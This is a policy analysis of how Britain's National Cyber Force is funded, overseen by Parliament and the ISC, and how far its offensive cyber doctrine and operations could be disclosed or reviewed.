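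At the joint committee's public hearing on offensive cyber on 3 March 2025, Twigg opened by asking Dwyer what sort of operations Britain carries out, then asked for specific examples. Dwyer mentioned support for the evacuation from Afghanistan, help for the National Crime Agency against cybercriminals, and action against Daesh, in which the NCF had reportedly degraded the group's drones. Stevens added that operations are very difficult to evaluate because outsiders do not always know which ones have taken place.

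The two academics were equally cautious about the force's resources and results. Dwyer found it hard to judge from outside whether the planned 3,000 staff were enough, because the government had not said publicly how it would match the force's tasks to its capacity. Stevens could not tell how much influence the military and intelligence sides each had. He thought the force's general direction matched the government's strategy, but considered it a separate question whether its operations were helping to achieve that strategy.

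Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chaired the Defence Committee, asked the witnesses whether the NCF's effectiveness was being closely scrutinised, as they and colleagues had recommended in 2021. They had suggested that the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, the National Audit Office or the ISC might do this. Dwyer explained who authorises operations but did not address effectiveness. Stevens believed there was plenty of scrutiny inside government but told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that public scrutiny was "currently lacking", partly because the ISC had not been working well. He meant that the public would have no way of knowing if something were wrong at the NCF, and was not suggesting that anything was.

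Neither witness claimed to have seen secret material. Their evidence is a good guide to what an informed outsider can establish, but it cannot show how closely the ISC was examining the force in private. They also spoke at a low point for the committee, less than three months after Parliament reappointed it and before it had its extra posts.

A year later, in its report *The National Security Strategy* (2026), the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained of "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. The committee also said it was unclear whether funding and cross-government accountability were adequate. Neither the report's executive summary nor its table of contents mentions the NCF, but the criticism fits the NCF because it answers to two departments and takes work from a third.

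### Following the £5 billion

The government's £5 billion commitment to the NCF would be about £500 million a year if spread evenly over the decade. That is enough to show up in most public accounts, but the NCF's money is harder to find because it comes from both the intelligence and defence budgets.

On the intelligence side, the Single Intelligence Account funds GCHQ and MI6, along with MI5. Spending from the account was £4.36 billion in 2022/23 and £4.87 billion in 2023/24. The ISC receives separate figures for each agency, but its published report redacts them because adversaries could use them to infer the scale and focus of each agency's work. The combined total also includes an item whose name is redacted. It might be the NCF, but nothing published confirms this.

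GCHQ's breakdown of its effort gives slightly more information. It groups offensive cyber with counter-terrorism, organised crime and counter-proliferation, and the group's share is redacted, as is the share for cyber security. The remaining categories, which include engineering and IT, added up to 61% in March 2024. If the shares total 100%, the two redacted shares make up the other 39%. Offensive cyber is part of that 39%, but there is no way to tell how much went to the NCF.

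Parliament can find out less about the Ministry of Defence's contribution to the NCF. Defence Intelligence's "core" spending was £415 million in 2023/24, but its total spending and a footnote to the core figure are redacted. The difference between core and total spending could include some of the ministry's contribution, but that contribution more probably comes from the much larger budget of Magowan's command, which the ISC's report does not cover.

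On 12 October 2026 the government published newer intelligence accounts, the Cabinet Office's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2025-26* (2026). These summarise the agencies' use of resources, so even a full breakdown would probably leave out what the Ministry of Defence and Dstl spend on the force. The £5 billion is not shown separately in public, but is split between the agencies' combined budget and the defence budget.

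The ISC can go further because it has the agencies' individual figures and can require more information about spending. But to work out what the NCF costs, it would have to add up contributions from four partners, one of which, Dstl, is not listed in the MoU. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, might find this easier because it has regular access to classified information for its work and its remit extends beyond the intelligence agencies.

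No committee is dedicated to examining the NCF's programmes and spending, though the government has accepted the case for such a committee for another secret and expensive part of defence. In June 2026 the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), which brings together Britain's nuclear weapons and submarine programmes, announced that ministers would seek to set up a new Commons committee to examine its programmes and spending.

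## Should the government disclose and review more?

The government has good reasons to keep individual cyber operations secret, but those reasons apply less strongly to the rules, limits and overall scale of the NCF's work. Independent reviewers could also examine operations afterwards without publicising them, though some of the harm from those operations would be very hard to measure.

### What the NCF disclosed in 2023

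The National Cyber Force published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* on 4 April 2023. The paper acknowledged that Britain had traditionally kept cyber operations highly secret, but said that the creation of the force and the money involved justified more openness. The force wanted to secure a "licence to operate" from the public.

The NCF says its operations follow three principles. It calls them "accountable", which it defines as legal, ethical and consistent with national values. It calls them "precise" because operators time and target them using a deep understanding of the systems involved, and "calibrated" because planners assess the likely impact, including the risk of escalation, and respond as circumstances change.

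Accountability usually means having to explain your actions to someone who can object. The NCF's definition of accountability covers only how its operators behave. The NCF discusses outside scrutiny separately and calls the British system one of the strongest in the world, but doesn't compare it with any other country's.

The most distinctive part of the paper is the "doctrine of cognitive effect". Some operations stop an adversary from doing something, such as publishing extremist videos. Others are meant to change what the adversary believes and therefore does. A commander whose messages keep arriving late, for example, may lose confidence in the network and hesitate to use it, and that loss of confidence can last longer than the technical fault. Destructive operations remain an option, but the NCF says it often gets the greatest effect by making a system work badly over a period of time,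 because an adversary can quickly replace one that has stopped working altogether.

The approach predates its name. In *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a set of six expert reactions published by the defence think tank RUSI, Rory Cormac compared the approach with British covert action during the Cold War. One programme in the 1960s secretly exposed information to sow confusion and induce paranoia.

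### What the paper leaves out

The examples in the paper are too general to check. The NCF says, for instance, that it has disrupted activities connected to sanctions evasion, and that behavioural science helped it constrain a sophisticated hacking group for longer than earlier operations had. It doesn't identify the group or say how long the effect lasted. Most of the strategy and doctrine behind these operations remains secret.

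Dan Lomas, another of the RUSI contributors, called oversight and authorisation "the elephant in the room". He said the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) had been quiet about the NCF, and asked what would happen when the Defence Secretary's priorities clashed with the Foreign Secretary's. Such disputes had happened before. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?*, a 2021 King's College London paper by Dwyer, Stevens and two others, quotes an account of GCHQ and the ministry fighting a "long and difficult battle" over who controlled particular operations. The paper proposes that a senior minister, perhaps the Prime Minister or the Chancellor, chair the ministerial group on cyber and settle these conflicts. It also proposes a deputy National Security Adviser for cyber.

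The NCF's commitment to international law is also less informative than it looks. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at RUSI, pointed out that Britain's interpretation of sovereignty leaves it more room for cyber operations in other countries. Many states disagree with that interpretation, so a target's government may consider an operation unlawful even if Britain considers it lawful. The NCF's paper does not explain how the force's operations relate to this dispute.

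Erica Lonergan thought the doctrine rested on untested assumptions about whether ambiguous and fragile cyber capabilities could change an adversary's behaviour as intended. She also noted a tension between keeping an operation deniable and using it to send a signal. This tension matters most when Britain wants to warn someone off, since a target who blames faulty equipment will not recognise the warning. It matters less when the aim is only to make the target distrust the equipment.

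### The case for secrecy

The National Cyber Force does not acknowledge its operations, partly to preserve ambiguity and partly to avoid helping adversaries improve their defences. For example, a militia might stop using its radios because they seem unreliable. If the government then announced that it had hacked the radios, the militia could replace them and trust the new ones.

Exposing a method could damage other operations too. The NCF builds "blocks of capability" that it can adapt to different targets, rather than designing each tool from scratch. A technical detail from an old operation against a criminal gang might therefore help a hostile state detect a current operation.

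Publicity could also invite retaliation. A government that privately suspects Britain of disabling one of its systems can choose not to respond, but it may feel obliged to if British ministers announce the attack. The NCF does not make this argument in its paper.

Even general statements of policy can carry risks. In RUSI's *Licence to Operate*, a 2026 article arguing for more openness, Riam Kim-McLeod accepts that governments are justifiably concerned about helping opponents or being held to red lines. If Britain promised never to attack certain kinds of network, for instance, a hostile state might move its military systems onto them.

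These arguments are convincing when applied to secrecy about current operations and technical methods, but much weaker when applied to secrecy about which minister decides or how the NCF weighs harm to bystanders. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, similarly accepted in his foreword to the King's College London paper that operations needed secrecy, but he saw "no good reason" why the country could not openly debate policy, oversight and strategic posture.

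When deciding how much of its policies to publish, the NCF could use the standard that the Intelligence and Security Committee sets for redactions. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023), the agencies must show clearly how publishing a passage would do damage, because the committee wants to remove as little as possible.

### Consent, deterrence and norms

The argument from consent is the most persuasive of the three usual arguments for publicity. Voters can't meaningfully support a policy if they don't know its limits. Kim-McLeod says transparency requires the government to keep up a public dialogue about its operations, but not to disclose every one. Kim-McLeod also suggests that a better-informed public might cope better with hostile cyber attacks and accept more of the risks of Britain's own operations, which could give the NCF more freedom to act.

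That last point is as much about winning support as about letting the public judge. Kim-McLeod wrote as a "Cyber Effects Fellow" and mentions that the NCF sponsors the Cyber Effects Network, so the criticism is probably friendly. The article recommends education, diplomacy and work with the private sector more than independent checks on the force.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker. Kim-McLeod argues that communicating a capability can discourage attacks, especially by criminals. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the Russian-language criminal forum XSS banned discussion of ransomware for fear of reprisals from law enforcement. But it is not clear that criminals would react the same way to a covert military and intelligence force.

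The NCF says there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a primary contributor to deterrence. Stevens went further in his RUSI contribution, arguing that threatening to punish adversaries with cyber operations does not work. He thought the NCF was more likely to help by denying adversaries the freedom to operate, which depends less on publicity.

Openness may do more to shape international norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave. Army Technology's *UK provides transparency on cyber operations* reported that Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, hoped the 2023 paper would provide a benchmark and help like-minded governments reach a shared vision. Kim-McLeod thinks the need has grown because the United States has withdrawn from several diplomatic forums and cyber organisations, leaving China and Russia more room to set the rules. Britain's accusations against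 other states would also be more credible if it explained its own conduct reliably.

To influence other states, though, Britain would have to accept limits that they could recognise. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* recommended that the NCF mainly carry out persistent, low-level operations against hostile hackers and support military operations. It called attacks on critical infrastructure a more controversial option. The NCF's 2023 paper promises due regard for UN norms but doesn't rule out such attacks. Other governments would learn more from a public statement of when, if ever, ministers would approve one than from the word "responsible".

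### Calls for more offensive action

By early 2026 some of the pressure on ministers was to use offensive cyber more. Lord Sedwill had recently told a parliamentary hearing on national security that Britain could not secure itself in cyberspace through resilience alone, and argued for "an offensive element to deterrence". According to WiredGov's *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning* (2026), he wanted the government to shift its investment away from a primary focus on resilience as it worked to meet NATO's new spending targets.

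The article agreed with Sedwill about the investment but described deterrence as outdated. It argued for continuous offensive operations to gain an advantage over adversaries. Neither position is in itself a call for more oversight. If ministers followed either recommendation, they would probably have more operations to approve, and the Commissioner's inspectors, whose budget was recently cut, would have more authorisations to check.

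### Regular reports from ministers

Neither the King's College London paper nor the six RUSI contributors recommended that ministers report on the NCF at fixed intervals. Joe Devanny, a co-author of the King's paper, came closest in his RUSI contribution. He described transparency as an ongoing process but thought regular updates from the NCF were unlikely. He suggested that the force explain how it applies its principles and publicise some successes, as the National Crime Agency had done with its operations against cybercrime websites.

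Examples would make the principles easier to understand, but the government would choose them. A report that covered only successes could raise public confidence in the NCF without revealing whether other operations had failed or harmed bystanders.

An annual statement to Parliament could be more useful if it had to cover the same subjects every year. It could show how many operations supported the armed forces, how many targeted terrorists, criminals or hostile states, and how many requests ministers refused. If the Foreign and Defence Secretaries both had to sign it, they would have to agree on which of them was responsible for what, which would answer part of Lomas's question.

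Even totals could help an adversary. A sudden rise in operations against states, for example, might reveal a new campaign. The government already redacts each intelligence agency's spending for a similar reason. Ministers could reduce this risk by publishing ranges or delaying the figures, though the public would then learn less from the statement.

A classified report to the ISC would avoid most of that difficulty. Some of it would repeat the quarterly information about the NCF that the committee already receives from GCHQ and Defence Intelligence. But that information comes from officials in two separate organisations, while a joint report would give the committee a single account from the two ministers who answer for the force, including any disagreements between them. It would also cost little to produce.

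### Reviewing proportionality afterwards

The NCF already reviews its own work. Its planning cycle ends with a stage called "Impact and Assessment", in which staff measure the results, learn from them and report. The force says it also learns from proposals that did not go ahead. The paper does not say whether anyone outside the force sees these assessments.

*The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* recommended continuous outside assessment of whether the government's strategy was succeeding in line with its legal and ethical obligations. This is broader than reviewing whether each operation was proportionate after it ends, which the paper did not specifically propose. But reviewers would need much of the same evidence for both.

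Under the legal tests, officials weigh expected harm against expected benefit before an operation. A review afterwards would compare those expectations with what happened. If planners repeatedly underestimated the disruption to other users of a server, for example, ministers could demand better evidence before approving similar operations. The Commissioner's statutory duty does not expressly include such reviews for disruptive operations abroad.

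An operation's effects on beliefs are much harder to assess than its effects on machines. An operator can usually see whether a server has stopped responding. To judge whether the operation changed the mind of the server's owner, analysts would need to know whether the owner noticed the fault, what the owner blamed for it and what the owner would have done otherwise. That might require intercepting the owner's messages, and the operation itself may have cut off that source. The National Cyber Force says it is working with partner assessment teams on new ways to measure effects.

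Operations that change what people believe can also cause harm. The NCF says it may try to create distrust within criminal gangs or terrorist cells. If a gang wrongly concluded that one of its members was an informer, it might attack that person or a relative. The operation would have had its intended effect on the gang's beliefs, but the attack would not appear in any technical record.

Harm to third parties may also go unreported because the victims do not know that Britain caused it. A small business that shares a server with a criminal group might lose its website and blame the hosting company. Its customers would be even harder to trace. The King's College London paper also raises the emotional effects that a state's threats to civilian infrastructure could have on civilians. Counting damaged machines would not measure those effects.

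Critics could reasonably object that reviewers would spend a lot of time producing uncertain answers, or judge operators with hindsight. Reviewing every operation would probably be excessive for a force that operates daily. Reviewers could instead examine a sample, along with any operation that went badly wrong, and judge planners on what they knew at the time. Even when reviewers could not measure the final harm, they could check whether planners had recorded the risks, looked for signs of damage and stopped when they found any.

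The Commissioner's office is probably best placed to do this, because its inspectors already see the authorisations and can work in secret. The Prime Minister could give it the remit by issuing a direction. The ISC could then look for patterns across a whole campaign and assess whether the campaign was worthwhile.

### A clearer remit for Parliament

The simplest way to settle the doubt over the ISC's remit would be to name the NCF in the Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) and state that the committee can examine the contributions of all the NCF's partners, including Dstl and the military planners. The committee would still have no right to demand information about current operations.

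The National Security Act 2023 requires the government to consider whether to alter or replace the MoU to reflect changes arising from the Act, as a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 5th December 2023* (2023) acknowledged. The duty doesn't require ministers to add the NCF to the MoU, but it would have given them a convenient opportunity to do so.

In the same statement, the government objected to wider changes in how committees receive secrets. It said that existing guidance already prevents departments from withholding information from parliamentary committees merely because it is classified, and that agreed processes exist for sharing sensitive material. These arrangements may help the Defence Committee get a particular document or briefing, but they do not equip it to examine the NCF regularly.

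In February 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the government would legislate to let the ISC summon witnesses and punish members of the intelligence services who misled it. Jarvis replied on 1 April that the Justice and Security Act 2013 was designed to ensure that the committee had the access it needed. Naming the NCF in the MoU would be a smaller step than such legislation, since it would only clarify whom the committee can question under its existing powers.

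Parliamentary scrutiny can change the rules for secret work without exposing an operation. A proposed amendment to the Serious Crime Act would have automatically exempted the intelligence services for offences overseas when their actions were necessary for their functions. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press notice annual report 2023–2025* (2025) records that the committee recommended a more limited defence to balance protection for officers with accountability, and that both Houses agreed.

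The planned Commons committee on defence nuclear spending offers another model, although the announcement did not propose a similar body for the NCF. An equivalent committee could check whether the NCF's £5 billion was buying the staff, technology and buildings that ministers had promised, and could follow spending across the intelligence and defence budgets. It would be less suited to judging operations, such as whether an attack on a particular server was proportionate. It would also need its own means of handling secrets and could duplicate the ISC's work, so extending the ISC's remit would probably be quicker and cheaper.
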